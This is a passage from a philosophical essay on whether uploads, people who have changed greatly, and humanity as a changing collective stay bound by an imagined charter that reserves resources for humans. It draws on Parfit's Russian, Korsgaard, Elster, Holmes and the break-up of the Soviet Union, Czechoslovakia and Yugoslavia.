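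This is a good answer to Wiley and Koene's claim that speed is irrelevant, but it doesn't specify how long an artificial neuron takes to become an old part of a brain, and real cases would depend on this. If it takes one second, surgeons could replace Ana's whole brain in an hour and more than 99.9% of it would be old at any moment. If it takes a month, the same operation would leave her with a brain made entirely of new parts. Weber says only that the time is probably more than zero. He also accepts that there must be either a sharp limit that nobody can find or a range of borderline cases, and observes that cars and ships have the same problem. The problem matters more for a person who has been promised a share of the world's resources.

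### The verdicts compared

Fusion reverses the problem of copying, because one later mind continues two earlier ones. If the new mind were identical to both Ana and the AI system, those two would have been the same being all along. The verdicts in the last column are inferences from each view's principles, not claims that Olson, Walker or Weber makes.

| View | Destructive scan | Harmless scan | Gradual replacement | Two copies | Fusion with an AI |
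|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, branching allowed | Upload is Ana | Both are Ana | Ana survives | Both are Ana | Ana survives if enough of her psychology does |
| Psychological continuity, no branching | Upload is Ana | Neither is Ana | Ana survives | Neither is Ana | Unclear, as the clause covers splits and not mergers |
| Same thinking hardware (Weber) | Ana is gone | Woman is Ana, upload is not | Ana survives if it is slow enough | Neither is Ana | Ana survives if the machinery joins her brain slowly |
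| Biological (Olson) | Ana is dead | Woman is Ana, upload is not | Ana survives while her body lives | Neither is Ana | Ana survives while her body lives |
| Repeatable pattern (Walker) | Same type, new token | Woman is both, upload is the type only | Same type, probably same token | Both are the type, neither is the token | Probably a new type |
| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | Nearly everything that matters survives | Both have what matters | Everything that matters survives | Each has what matters | What matters survives to a degree |

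The theories agree most about gradual replacement. Fusion would be the most difficult case for the charter, which gives Ana a vote and the AI system none. On the biological view, the fused being keeps Ana's vote as long as her heart beats, even if the AI does nearly all the thinking.

### Can other people settle the matter?

Walker suggests that if metaphysics cannot decide between the theories, society may choose the one with the best effects. If the law held that a new body means a new person, a murderer could escape guilt by stepping into a replicating machine, because the person who came out would not have existed at the time of the crime. A signer who regretted the charter's restrictions could likewise escape them by uploading. This is a good reason to hold uploads responsible, but a legislature could do so without believing that they are the people who were scanned.

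Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, go further and argue that personal identity is largely a social product. They compare a wristwatch with a prime minister. People make both, but the watch would still be a watch if its makers vanished, while a prime minister holds office only as long as others accept the procedure that put her there. They think that much of what we mean by "the same person", such as having the same marriage, property and debts, depends on other people's acceptance in the same way.

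Their main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists search for a child they believe is the reincarnation of the last one, using letters, oracles and tests in which the child picks out the dead man's belongings. The monks then raise him in the role until he thinks of himself as the Dalai Lama. Bamford and Danaher do not share the belief, but they think the practice shows that a community can carry an identity from one body to another without any technology. They expect people to accept an upload more readily if it has more of the original's memories, looks like her, arrives without a long gap, and replaces her gradually. One of them thinks there is no further fact about which person a body is, while the other suspects that their theory leaves something out.

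It is hard to apply this to the charter without circular reasoning. Suppose 5 billion of the 8 billion makers have had destructive scans, and everyone votes on whether uploads are makers. All the uploads vote yes and everyone else votes no. If officials count every ballot, the uploads win by 5 billion to 3 billion, which confirms the decision to count their ballots. If officials count only the ballots of people whose status nobody disputes, the uploads lose by 3 billion to zero, which confirms the decision to exclude them.

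A community can avoid the circle by deciding one case at a time. Undisputed members judge the first upload, and if they accept her, she helps to judge the second. Earlier decisions thus settle who votes on each new case, much as established monks recognise a new Dalai Lama. But much would depend on who applied first, and the judges would have a stake in the outcome. If officials divided the human share equally among recognised humans, the 3 billion could each receive 2.7 times as much by rejecting the 5 billion.

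Communities can also split. In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy as the Panchen Lama, another of the highest figures in Tibetan Buddhism, and the Chinese government installed a different boy.

Even in an honest and united community, if later opinion decides who made the commitment, the people whose judgment the makers distrusted gain a power over it that nobody meant them to have. Social acceptance can certainly settle who exercises a maker's rights, just as it settles who is prime minister. It is much less clear that it can settle who voted ten years ago, because the vote was over before the question of acceptance arose.

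### What practitioners expect

People who have thought hard about being emulated may disagree about whether they would survive it. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 people invited, 22 responded. The survey asked them what they thought of brain emulation as "a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Anyone not interested in biostasis could answer for someone they knew who had signed up.

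| Would emulation be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 |
| Lean towards yes | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards no | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 |

Of the 22, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards yes. Even if the sample had been random, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. But McKenzie and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and the speakers at a biostasis conference. They warn that practitioners are likely to be optimists, partly because their careers and income may depend on the field, and several of the authors work for or own companies and organisations in it. They also admit that "mostly" and "fully" should have been separate answers. Someone who thought an upload would be 60% Ana would have had to choose the same option as someone who had no doubts.

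Other groups are less confident. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a poll of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, which 40% called death and 35% called survival. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but neither result suggests that the experts are converging.

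The evidence about ordinary people's views is weaker. Walker asked students and friends whether they would step into a teletransporter, and most said they would not. He calls this an "extremely limited and informal survey", and his question involved new biological bodies, not computers. In a proper experiment, researchers could give people all five of Ana's cases and ask separately whether she survives, whether she voted and whether she should get her share. People may well give different answers to the three questions.

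One respondent to the biostasis survey remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast will still be enthusiastic, while that of a sceptic will be alarmed to find itself running on a computer. This is a problem for anyone who plans to settle the question by asking the uploads. If Ana believed before the scan that she would survive it, her upload will sincerely report that she did, whichever theory of identity is true.

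### When the maker no longer exists

Suppose all 8 billion makers of the charter undergo destructive scans, and each is uploaded once. On the biological view, they are all dead. Weber's argument leads to the same result, because the scan destroys the hardware that did their thinking. If they had all chosen gradual replacement and kept their bodies, both views would count them as still alive.

Believers in psychological continuity would say that all 8 billion makers of the commitment still exist. But if their theory has a no-branching clause, anyone who stole the files and started a second copy of each upload would end the existence of every maker, without harming or waking any of the uploads. If the theory allows branching, all the copies are makers, and officials have to work out how many votes and shares the copies should have.

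On Walker's view, the makers still exist as types, but the original tokens are gone. On Parfit's view, when there are two copies, the maker has strictly ceased to exist, but this matters very little because each copy still has the memories and intentions with which she voted. Someone who is not the maker might still have to keep the maker's promise, as an heir may have to pay a dead person's debts.

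## Does a commitment still bind a person who has changed greatly?

On the day Ana's upload wakes, it wants everything she wanted when she voted. Forty years later it may want something very different, and so may a woman who was never uploaded. If either of them now thinks the charter was a mistake, does the old vote still oblige them to keep it?

### Parfit's Russian

The best-known case comes from Parfit's essay *Later selves and moral principles*. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that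 if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self.

The ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well refuse. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband wants would betray the young man she married.

The Russian's wife is in much the same position as Ulysses's crew, but Parfit thinks the cases differ. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, he can ignore your begging later because addiction clouds your judgment, and the Sirens' song does the same to Ulysses. This explanation doesn't require the person begging to be someone new. Parfit stipulates that nothing clouds the Russian's judgment. Most people believe that someone whose judgment is clear can always waive a promise made to them, whatever it was about. So if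 the husband cannot waive this one, the reason must be that he is in some sense not the man who received it.

Parfit can make sense of this because psychological connectedness comes in degrees. You have far more direct links with yourself yesterday than with yourself at seven. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, puts Parfit's threshold for "strong" connectedness at half or more of the links that hold from one day to the next in almost anyone's life. Parfit then assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to give it less weight, and in extreme cases none. People already think this way about relatives. They feel they owe a good deal to a sister, less to a cousin, and perhaps nothing to a very distant cousin. A promise may likewise weaken as the person who made it changes. Parfit claims only that his view of identity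 makes this more plausible, not that it follows.

Either the person who makes a promise or the person who receives it may change greatly. You can allow for changes in the other person by saying "I shall help you, and all your later selves". It is much less clear that you can add "and so will all my later selves", because that looks like making a promise on someone else's behalf. A charter could therefore protect Ana and all her later selves, but it would be harder to bind those later selves to her commitments.

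### Free of one promise, powerless over another

If the middle-aged Russian is a different person from the young one, he never made the young man's commitments and need not keep them. But the wife made her promise to the young man, so the middle-aged man has no authority to release her from it. Parfit compares her promise to one made to a friend, who has since died, to help the friend's children.

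If forty years have made Ana a new person, she can say that she never agreed to deny new digital minds a vote. But she could not release the other signers from their promises to the original Ana, and she might not be able to claim the original Ana's share either.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, thinks Parfit applies this view only where it suits his argument. If one self cannot commit another, the young Russian in Parfit's example had no right to sign away estates that his later self would inherit. He could give away only what he received while he was still the same self, and then nobody would have asked to revoke the gift.

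Parfit could reply that giving something away is different from making a promise for someone else. A woman who leaves her farm to charity disappoints her grandson, but she hasn't made him promise anything. This reply works when the giver owns the farm, but the Russian signed years before he inherited the estates. If his ideals faded before then, the young man who signed gave away land he never owned. The model charter has a similar weakness. Its makers can divide what they hold on the first day, but it reserves 10% of all resources, which presumably includes whatever later people find or build.

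Beck points out that wives change too. About twenty years pass between the promise and the husband's request, and Parfit admits that he remembers very little of his own life twenty years earlier. If that is long enough to make a new husband, it may also make a new wife, who never promised anything. Perhaps both have changed only in part. She keeps some of her duty. But he keeps some of his power to cancel it, because he still has many of his old memories, traits and projects. Beck says it is unclear whether his remaining power is enough to cancel her remaining duty.

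A simple formula, which neither of them offers, makes the guess easier. Let *w* be the wife's connectedness with the woman who made the promise, and *h* the husband's with the man who received it, each from 0 to 1. Suppose her duty has strength *w* and he can cancel a fraction *h* of it. Once he has asked her to revoke the document, her remaining duty is *w* × (1 − *h*).

If the couple change at the same rate, never more than 0.25 of the duty remains, because he can cancel nearly all of it in the early years and she has hardly any left by the time he can't. Parfit's verdict holds only if the husband changes much faster than his wife. If *w* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.2, for example, 0.72 of the duty remains. Parfit had such a difference in mind and thought it would be rare, but uploads could make it common. A mind running at five times human speed would live through a century while its neighbours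 aged twenty years.

Beck's last objection is that a marriage also rests on a promise, which ends when one spouse dies. If the husband's loss of his ideals amounts to his death, his wife became a widow that day, and she is no longer the wife whose consent the document requires. A trustee or judge whose authority to guard a settlement came from an old oath could lose that authority in the same way. A change large enough to free people from a commitment might also remove the person who was supposed to enforce it.

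### Korsgaard and having one life to lead

Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, objects that people ask for promises because they want commitments that survive changes of mind. He imagines a rich investor who stops a struggling artist from throwing himself off a bridge. The investor makes the artist famous and asks only for help if he ever needs it. Years later the investor is living on the street and asks for that help. Both men have changed so much that, on Parfit's view, the artist could reasonably say neither party to the agreement still exists. Palmer thinks everyone would find this reply repugnant.

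He also asks what it could mean to have a partial duty to keep a secret. This is less of a problem, because a partial duty could be one that gives way to smaller reasons than a full duty would. You might reveal an old secret to spare a friend some embarrassment, but a recent one only to prevent serious harm.

Palmer's own position is close to that of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard grants Parfit, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes her the same subject of experiences over time. She then asks what makes anyone a single person even at a single moment. Suppose the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and sent contradictory orders to your limbs. Neither could get anything done until they agreed, because they share one body. When you deliberate, you also think of yourself as choosing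 between your desires rather than waiting to see which one wins.

Similar reasons apply over time. Careers, friendships and families take years, so a self that lasted only for the present could not pursue them. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." Parfit compares a person to a nation, which is just people living together in certain ways. Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which those people create by adopting procedures for settling conflicts and making decisions. A state can sign treaties even though nothing mysterious underlies it.

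Korsgaard also thinks it matters who caused a change. You can become very different and remain the same person if you changed yourself, but perhaps not if a mad surgeon changed you. The method matters less. Someone who overcomes cowardice with medication is still herself, provided she wanted courage for good reasons and gained real courage.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* raises two doubts about this kind of argument. The philosopher Galen Strawson reports little sense that his present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the future, yet he seems able to act perfectly well. The need to act may also unify only certain stretches of a life, and these could be the same stretches in which psychological connectedness is strong. If so, Korsgaard would often agree with Parfit.

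Her argument is also hard to use in defense of precommitment, because a state remains the same state when it repeals its own laws. If the middle-aged Russian is the same agent as the young socialist, he can be held to the young man's promises, but he can also release his wife from the promise she made to the young man.

### Promises to oneself

People sometimes promise themselves to drink less or save more. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody could be bound to himself, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains, the philosopher Marcus Singer turned this into an argument in the 1950s:

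1. If you owe someone a duty, that person has a right against you.
2. Anyone who has a right against you can give it up and so release you.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

Singer concludes that you cannot owe a duty to yourself and that a promise to yourself is only a resolution. If humanity is one continuing party, its promises to itself may also be only resolutions.

Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, rejects the third premise and argues that people can release themselves. Connie Rosati similarly argues that a promise to yourself may bind you until you cancel it, just as a debtor still owes money even though the creditor could forgive the debt at any time. Paul Schofield replies that a duty you can escape just by deciding to doesn't constrain you in the way duties are supposed to.

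Yuliya Kanygina may have the most useful answer for precommitment. She thinks that cancelling such a duty takes more than a passing wish. She describes Linda, a diabetic who wants some cake and tells herself that a piece or two can't hurt. Linda knows the risks but is too weak-willed to think about them properly, so she hasn't validly released herself from her duty. Consent to surgery has to meet similar conditions. The model charter's majority rule is a rough substitute because it at least makes cancellation slow, but officials who count the votes can't tell how many voters, like Linda, were too weak-willed to think properly about the risks.

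The Russian could have avoided the problem by making his promise to the peasants. They could then have released him, but would have had no reason to, even if his ideals changed. Only humans adopt the model charter, so humans alone can cancel it. If they had also made binding promises to new digital minds, they would need those minds' agreement to cancel those promises, however much the humans had changed.

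Some philosophers think the later self is the one who needs protection. Schofield argues that people have a duty to themselves not to hamper their future choices, and he gives the young Russian as an example of someone who violates it. Critics say this duty would make it wrong to take a medicine that cures a severe illness today but has unpleasant side effects later.

Viganò (2023) defends a more limited claim in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*. She says a future self has a "right to an open present", meaning a right to pursue her own principles when her time comes. A girl who hopes to become a professional athlete may train hard, but she should also get a general education in case she later wants a different life. Once a person's core principles have changed, she may abandon her earlier self's plans, and Viganò thinks carrying them out anyway would be inauthentic.

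Viganò requires the earlier self to preserve only what anybody would need to pursue any set of principles, such as health, education, an income and basic rights. By this standard, the young Russian could give away the estates as long as he left his older self enough to live on. A charter that guaranteed everyone a minimum would also pass easily, since it would help later people live by whatever principles they had. A charter that forbade later people to share power with new digital minds would be harder to justify to those who had come to think the ban unjust.

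### A dilemma for precommitment

Precommitments seem to have unattractive results whether or not a change of values can make a new person. People make them to guard against a change in their own values, so if that change makes a new person, the precommitment binds somebody else in exactly the cases it was meant for. If a person stays the same person however much their values change, a precommitment can bind someone who shares almost nothing with the person who made it.

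The first is less general than it seems. Many precommitments guard against craving, panic or exhaustion, which cloud a person's judgment without making her someone else. A gambler who asks a casino to turn him away is still the same man when he comes back a month later. Only a lasting change of values raises the problem. But lasting change is a large part of what humanity would have to fear. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may acquire new, self-protecting motives.

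Even then, the precommitment might work, since ropes hold a man to a mast whether or not he has a duty to stay there. But it would need a different justification, because tying up somebody else is usually harder to defend than tying up yourself. The young Russian could no longer say that he was only restraining himself, and would have to argue that the peasants' claim to the land was strong enough to justify restraining another man. Likewise, defenders of the charter would have to argue that it protects people from serious harm, as they would for any law that restricts people who never voted for it. Seip's remark that people in politics only ever try to bind others would then apply even to those who meant to bind themselves.

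The second result is easier to accept, because people already accept something like it. Most would hold Palmer's artist to his word however much he had changed. They would be less willing to hold him to a promise, made at twenty, never to leave a religion he no longer believed in at sixty. The difference is that the investor was relying on the artist, while the promise about religion restricts only the man who made it.

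Some theories avoid the second result by making authority depend on values that the person still has. *Binding the Self* does this, and Viganò cites Krister Bykvist's similar view that a past preference counts only if you still have it. But these theories bring back a version of the first problem, because they cancel the young Russian's commitment as soon as he stops being a socialist, which is when he wanted it to take effect. His wife would need to know how he came to change to decide whether that is a good result.

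### The Russian's case, three times

In the first version he just gets older. At forty-five he is cynical about politics, but he still recognises his debts, his friends and his marriage, and it would be odd if the only thing to lapse were the commitment he now finds burdensome. Parfit would ask how much he has changed, while Korsgaard would also ask whether he changed himself. She thinks convictions that people reach by thinking are more truly their own than ones that merely arise in them. If he came to reject socialism after years of study, the new view is his own. If he just got used to being comfortable, it is less clearly his, and his wife has more reason to be suspicious. But growing comfortable is an ordinary part of life and seems too slight a change to end a person's existence. He can probably release her from her promise to him, though she may still think she owes the land to the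 peasants.

In the second version, technicians scan and upload him at thirty, and the upload is as firm a socialist as he was. It doesn't want to revoke the document, but it finds a mistake that would give the land to the village landlords instead of the peasants, and it asks her to let it correct this. On Parfit's view, the upload can release her from her promise, because nearly all the psychological connections are intact. On the biological view, the young man died in the scanner and nobody can now release her, although the upload knows what he wanted better than anyone else alive. This bad result suggests that shared values can matter more than identity when someone has to interpret a commitment.

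Korsgaard would probably side with the upload. She accepts that a "series-person", whose body a machine replaces with a replica every year, would be one person, because she could carry out plans and keep up relationships. By the same reasoning, a single upload that took over the Russian's life could be the same agent. But Korsgaard denies that several simultaneous copies would make up one person, since they would not necessarily lead a common life. If there were two uploads, it is therefore doubtful that either could release the wife without the other.

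If the scan were harmless, the situation would be stranger, because the cynical husband and the socialist upload could both give her instructions. In a similar case that Palmer discusses, you promise to look after a friend's money while she uses a teletransporter, which damages her slightly and makes an undamaged replica of her somewhere else. Both then ask you for the money. On Parfit's view, you seem to have a stronger commitment to the replica, which Palmer takes as an objection. If the promise concerned her ideals instead of her money, preferring the replica would be more reasonable. The Russian's wife might well think that the upload, not her husband, was the man she had made her promise to.

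In the third version, the Russian receives a gene therapy that makes him a far better reasoner. After a year's work, he concludes that if the peasants receive the land outright, moneylenders will own most of it within ten years. He wants to revoke the document and put the land in a trust for them. He had asked his wife to disregard him if he lost his ideals, but he still has them, so she should agree if she believes him.

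Suppose instead that better reasoning leads him to give up socialism altogether. If she follows his old instructions literally, she must treat him as gone. But in the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, he asked her to regard the later man as a "corrupted later self", and it isn't obvious that a man who has reasoned his way to a better view is corrupt. If his judgment has improved rather than worsened, the original reason for the promise is gone, even though its wording still applies.

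Korsgaard's account also favours him if he chose the therapy himself and reached his new view through his own thinking. If he took it to improve his memory and lost his sympathy for the poor as a side effect, he did not choose the change that matters. The wife's main difficulty is that she may not be able to tell which happened. He could probably argue convincingly for a conclusion he had reached out of greed, and she might not find the flaw. She could reasonably ask him to persuade people who gain nothing from the decision, or to make predictions she can check. Until he does, she has some reason to refuse even if he is right. Unmodified voters would be in her position if their enhanced neighbours announced that the charter was a mistake.

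### Obligations without identity

Perhaps a commitment can bind a later person who isn't the one who made it. Parfit says it may make sense to believe that people inherit their parents' commitments, in which case later selves could inherit commitments too. He adds that most people don't think their commitments bind their children, so they may be less inclined to think that these commitments bind their later selves.

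Inheritance law is more lenient than either extreme. Under English and American law, creditors collect a dead person's debts from the estate, and heirs do not ordinarily have to pay more than they inherit. They can usually refuse the inheritance too. An heir takes on the burden because she takes the property, so nobody has to decide whether she is in any sense the same person as the deceased.

The same principle would answer many of the questions about Ana. If her upload draws her share under the charter, it should accept the conditions attached to that share, whether it is Ana, her later self or somebody new. It couldn't take the money and then reject the restrictions because the woman who agreed to them had died. If it refused the share, it would need some other reason to respect the charter, such as the harm that breaking it would do to others.

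New digital minds, by contrast, did not make the charter, and under its terms they inherit nothing from those who did. Succession therefore gives them no reason to accept its restrictions, though a fair settlement might, by offering them something in return.

The power to release someone from a promise is harder to pass on than the duty to keep one. A man who inherits a loan can forgive the borrower, because the claim now belongs to him. But the promise the Russian's wife made was meant to restrain the man her husband might become, so it would make no sense for that man to inherit the power to cancel it. The charter avoids this difficulty by attaching the power to a status instead of a particular person. Anyone who counts as human on the day of the vote can help amend the charter, including people born a century after its makers died.

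## What makes humanity the same party when its members change?

A century after the charter is adopted, perhaps nobody who voted for it will be left, but people will probably still say that humanity made it. They will be talking about humanity as if it were one very old person, a habit that Jon Elster came to distrust.

### Elster's change of mind

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster suggested that regular elections might be a way for voters to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness. Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) quotes Elster's retraction from 2000: "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind."

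In *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish translation of his self-criticism, Elster warns that treating societies as large individuals can be very misleading. He gives the example of Louis XVI, who in July 1789 massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. Remembering this, the assembly used its constitution of 1791 to bar the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. Formally the French state was binding itself, but the king, whom the rule restrained, had no say in it. Elster also imagines that 51% of a constitution's drafters favour strong property rights and fear that they will soon be outnumbered. They can require a two-thirds vote for any change, which restrains only their opponents.

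Nobody could use the second trick with the model charter, because a simple majority can amend it. But new digital minds would be in a weaker position than the king, who could at least veto ordinary laws.

Elster also notes that a man who inherits a fortune can put it in a certificate that he cannot cash for a year, and the bank will hold him to it. A society, however, has nothing outside itself to hold it to its commitments, apart from bodies like the International Monetary Fund. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, similarly asks what could serve as Ulysses's ropes for a whole political community. Humanity as a whole has no outside body like the IMF. Powerful digital minds would be the first outsiders able to hold it to its word, but they are also the party that the charter is meant to restrain.

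Elster still thinks the idea has some value. In 1989–90, Hungary's constituent assembly created a court that could strike down parliament's laws, and he accepts this as deliberate self-binding. He counts a rule as self-binding if its makers meant it to restrict both themselves and people who would later be in the same situation. An unmodified voter in 2150 might be in much the same situation as Ana was when she voted. This is harder to say of an upload, even one that remembers voting.

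### How a crowd could bind itself

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a government can rest on consent if its founders' decisions pre-empt everyone else's. According to Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Holmes answers that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a way of deciding. If the procedure were always open to challenge, whoever lost a vote could demand a different kind of vote. So founders who make the procedure hard to change help later generations to act.

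This also shows what is wrong with the comparison to Ulysses. He was already the captain of a crew that obeyed him when he told them to tie him up. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, points out that a population with no decision rules, and no clear boundary between members and nonmembers, cannot give such an order.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that choosing a procedure is not really precommitment, because it doesn't rule out any particular decision. He also doubted that a constitution could work like Ulysses's ropes. Citizens disagree in good faith, he argued, so when a later majority rejects the founders' view, opinion has shifted, and there is no reason to think the founders thought more clearly than their successors. Ulysses also gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret a constitution's abstract principles.

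Kis accepts both differences but thinks precommitment can survive them. A community needs only good evidence that one way of deciding goes wrong less often than another. It doesn't have to believe that it is saner now than it will be later. A voter among millions has little reason to study a complicated bill, because her vote will almost certainly change nothing. A member of parliament has expert advice and a vote that may count. But she may support a policy she knows to be unjust because she would otherwise lose her seat, so it can make sense to let a court overrule parliament. The people don't need to instruct either body in advance, because they can vote members out or amend the constitution afterwards.

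This gives the charter a better defence than the story of the Sirens does. Its supporters could argue only that AIs would find it harder to manipulate a vote of all humans than to lobby a few hundred legislators, without claiming that people today are especially wise about digital minds. Even that argument is uncertain, because Kis's point about information counts against it. An enhanced voter might master the subject in an afternoon, while unmodified voters are the busy, poorly informed people he worries about.

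Kis also thinks that a community governs itself only if it treats all its members as equals. If it systematically mistreats some of them, it has split into a group that rules and a group that obeys. By this standard, if officials removed uploads from the electoral register but still enforced the charter against them, the uploads would no longer be restraining themselves through the charter. New digital minds could object on the same grounds only if they were members. Kis is writing about citizens of existing states and doesn't explain how to decide who belongs.

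Rothwell rejects an assumption she finds on both sides of this debate, that people can have only commitments they chose. In her view, people acquire commitments from the natural world and from social practices whether they like it or not, and can choose only whether and when to fulfil, break or undo them. On this view, a constitution is not objectionable just because it commits people who never agreed to it.

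If Rothwell is right, Ana's upload is committed to the charter from the moment it wakes up, whether or not it is Ana. But so is every new digital mind, and a tyrant's subjects could acquire commitments under his laws in the same way. Rothwell separates her notion of legitimacy from moral acceptability, so she can say that someone is committed to an unjust rule. Her answer is therefore less useful than it first seems, because the upload will want to know why it should respect the charter, and being told that it is already committed doesn't give it a sufficient reason.

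### Is humanity an agent?

Holmes thinks that Ulysses had a way of deciding and a known membership, and that a mere population lacks both. A parliament has both, but humanity has neither. Its 8 billion people have no procedure for adopting anything, and they agree about who is human mainly because they have not yet faced a hard case.

Lawyers sometimes treat humanity as an owner. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea vests the mineral resources of the deep seabed in mankind as a whole, and an international authority acts on mankind's behalf. But states wrote the convention, and the United States voted against it, so humanity is the beneficiary of a commitment that it did not make.

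A group of states acting by treaty is also a more realistic maker of the charter. A state has officials who can speak for it, and it still owes what it promised after those officials die. But states can leave treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A treaty would also only move the question of membership to each government, which would have to decide whether Ana's upload was a citizen.

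The model charter avoids the problem by having all 8 billion people adopt it. No real settlement could do that, but Madison's argument in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) gives a reason to imagine it. He argues that majority rule is itself an agreement, so in strict theory everybody has to accept it before a majority can outvote anyone. Once everybody has accepted the charter, humanity has a decision procedure for at least one subject, and in that narrow area the charter would create the agent it is supposed to bind. But the charter leaves "human" undefined, so it would still be unsettled who could vote.

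### Four accounts of a lasting party

Suppose humanity does become an agent in this way. The simplest view is that it remains the same party as long as most of its original members survive. In *Politics*, Aristotle considers two alternatives for cities, whose citizens are always dying and being born. A city may be like a river, which we call the same although its water keeps changing. Or, as he prefers, it may be a partnership in a constitution. He compares this to how we call a tragic chorus and a comic chorus different even when the performers are the same people. If form matters in this way, a city can stay the same even when all its inhabitants are new.

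The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argues that self-government takes time, because a people governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over generations, even when it prefers something else at the moment. Humanity might then be the same party for as long as later people carry on that project.

The table applies these accounts to three scenarios. In the slow one, 1% of the remaining biological people have destructive scans each year. In the sudden one, 6 billion of the 8 billion have them within a month. In the split, 5 billion uploads and 3 billion biological people form separate societies, and each claims to be humanity.

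| What makes it the same party | Slow uploading | Sudden mass upload | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the same members | Depends on whether uploads are the makers | Same party if they are; otherwise it ends within the month | The uploads have the better claim if they are makers; otherwise the biological society does |
| An overlapping chain of members | Same party | Same party if uploads are links in the chain, doubtful if not | Both societies continue it |
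| The same institutions | Same party while the votes and courts continue | Same party if they survive the month | Whichever society keeps them, and both may |
| A shared project of self-government | Same party if uploads take up the project | The same, but it takes years to find out | Both, if both live up to the charter |

Slow uploading causes the least trouble because humanity would change little from one year to the next. If 1% of the remaining biological humans uploaded each year, and nobody were born or died, half of humanity would have uploaded after 69 years. But a chain of overlapping stages can connect things that have almost nothing in common. The Latin of the Roman Empire became both Portuguese and Romanian, even though children always understood their parents' speech. A chain can also branch, as Latin did, so it cannot settle which of two societies is humanity.

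Institutions are easier to check, as long as people agree on which features matter. Rothwell (2017), in *The Constitution of Theseus*, argues that constitutional precommitment makes sense only if a constitution has some essential features and others that can change. In the model charter, for example, equal shares might be essential and the 10% figure changeable. Uploads and unmodified people would probably disagree about which features are essential.

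On Aristotle's view, the party that made the charter would still exist after a sudden mass upload if the courts and elections carried on as before. Its 2 billion remaining biological members might find this hard to accept, since 6 billion uploaded voters with different needs could now outvote them. They would be like minority shareholders after a takeover. The company still owes its old debts, but the minority can no longer count on the new owners to share their aims.

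Rubenfeld's account explains why they would worry, because it makes the project's continuity depend on what the uploads later do. The uploads continue the project if they keep honouring the equal shares and amend the charter only to serve its original purpose, but not if they dismantle the project, even if they follow the amendment procedure perfectly. But officials must decide whom to register for the next vote long before anyone can judge how the uploads have behaved.

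### What uploading adds to births and deaths

Humanity's membership already changes. About 130 million people are born each year and about 60 million die, and hardly anyone thinks this threatens treaties. If uploading only replaced members in another way, it would not threaten the charter either.

A child is born knowing nothing about the charter, and the people she will replace have about two decades to explain it to her. An upload is already an adult and remembers voting, but its interests can change overnight. A child needs food and shelter, as her parents did, and would suffer as they would if the human share disappeared. An upload needs neither, and may soon have more in common with the minds that the charter restrains than with other people.

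Generational change is also slow and goes in one direction. People cannot replace three quarters of the electorate in a month by having children, and a granddaughter does not claim to be her grandmother. But if a scan creates an upload without harming the original person, both could sincerely claim to be the same voter. If they joined different societies, each society would include someone who remembered making the charter.

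### When two societies both claim to be humanity

In *Rousseau's Sovereignty and the Concept of Constitutional Identity*, Schweber allows that a people may create a constitution with several competing claims to its identity. International lawyers have dealt with such claims when states broke up, without relying on any one theory of what makes a state the same state over time.

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia told the United Nations that it was continuing the Soviet membership, and took over the permanent seat on the Security Council. Ten other former republics had agreed to support this, and no UN member formally objected. Russia also ended up with most of the Soviet Union's foreign debts and assets.

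When Czechoslovakia split a year later, by contrast, neither the Czech Republic nor Slovakia claimed to be the old state, although the Czechs kept its flag. Both applied to the UN as new members and accepted the old state's treaties. They divided most of the federal property about two to one, in line with their populations.

Serbia and Montenegro kept the name Yugoslavia and claimed its UN membership, as Russia had claimed the Soviet Union's. The other former Yugoslav republics objected, and in 1992 the UN refused to let the country continue the membership automatically. It joined as a new member in 2000. Russia's neighbours had accepted its claim, and this mattered much more than the difference in size. Russia had about 51% of the Soviet population, while Serbia and Montenegro had about 44% of Yugoslavia's.

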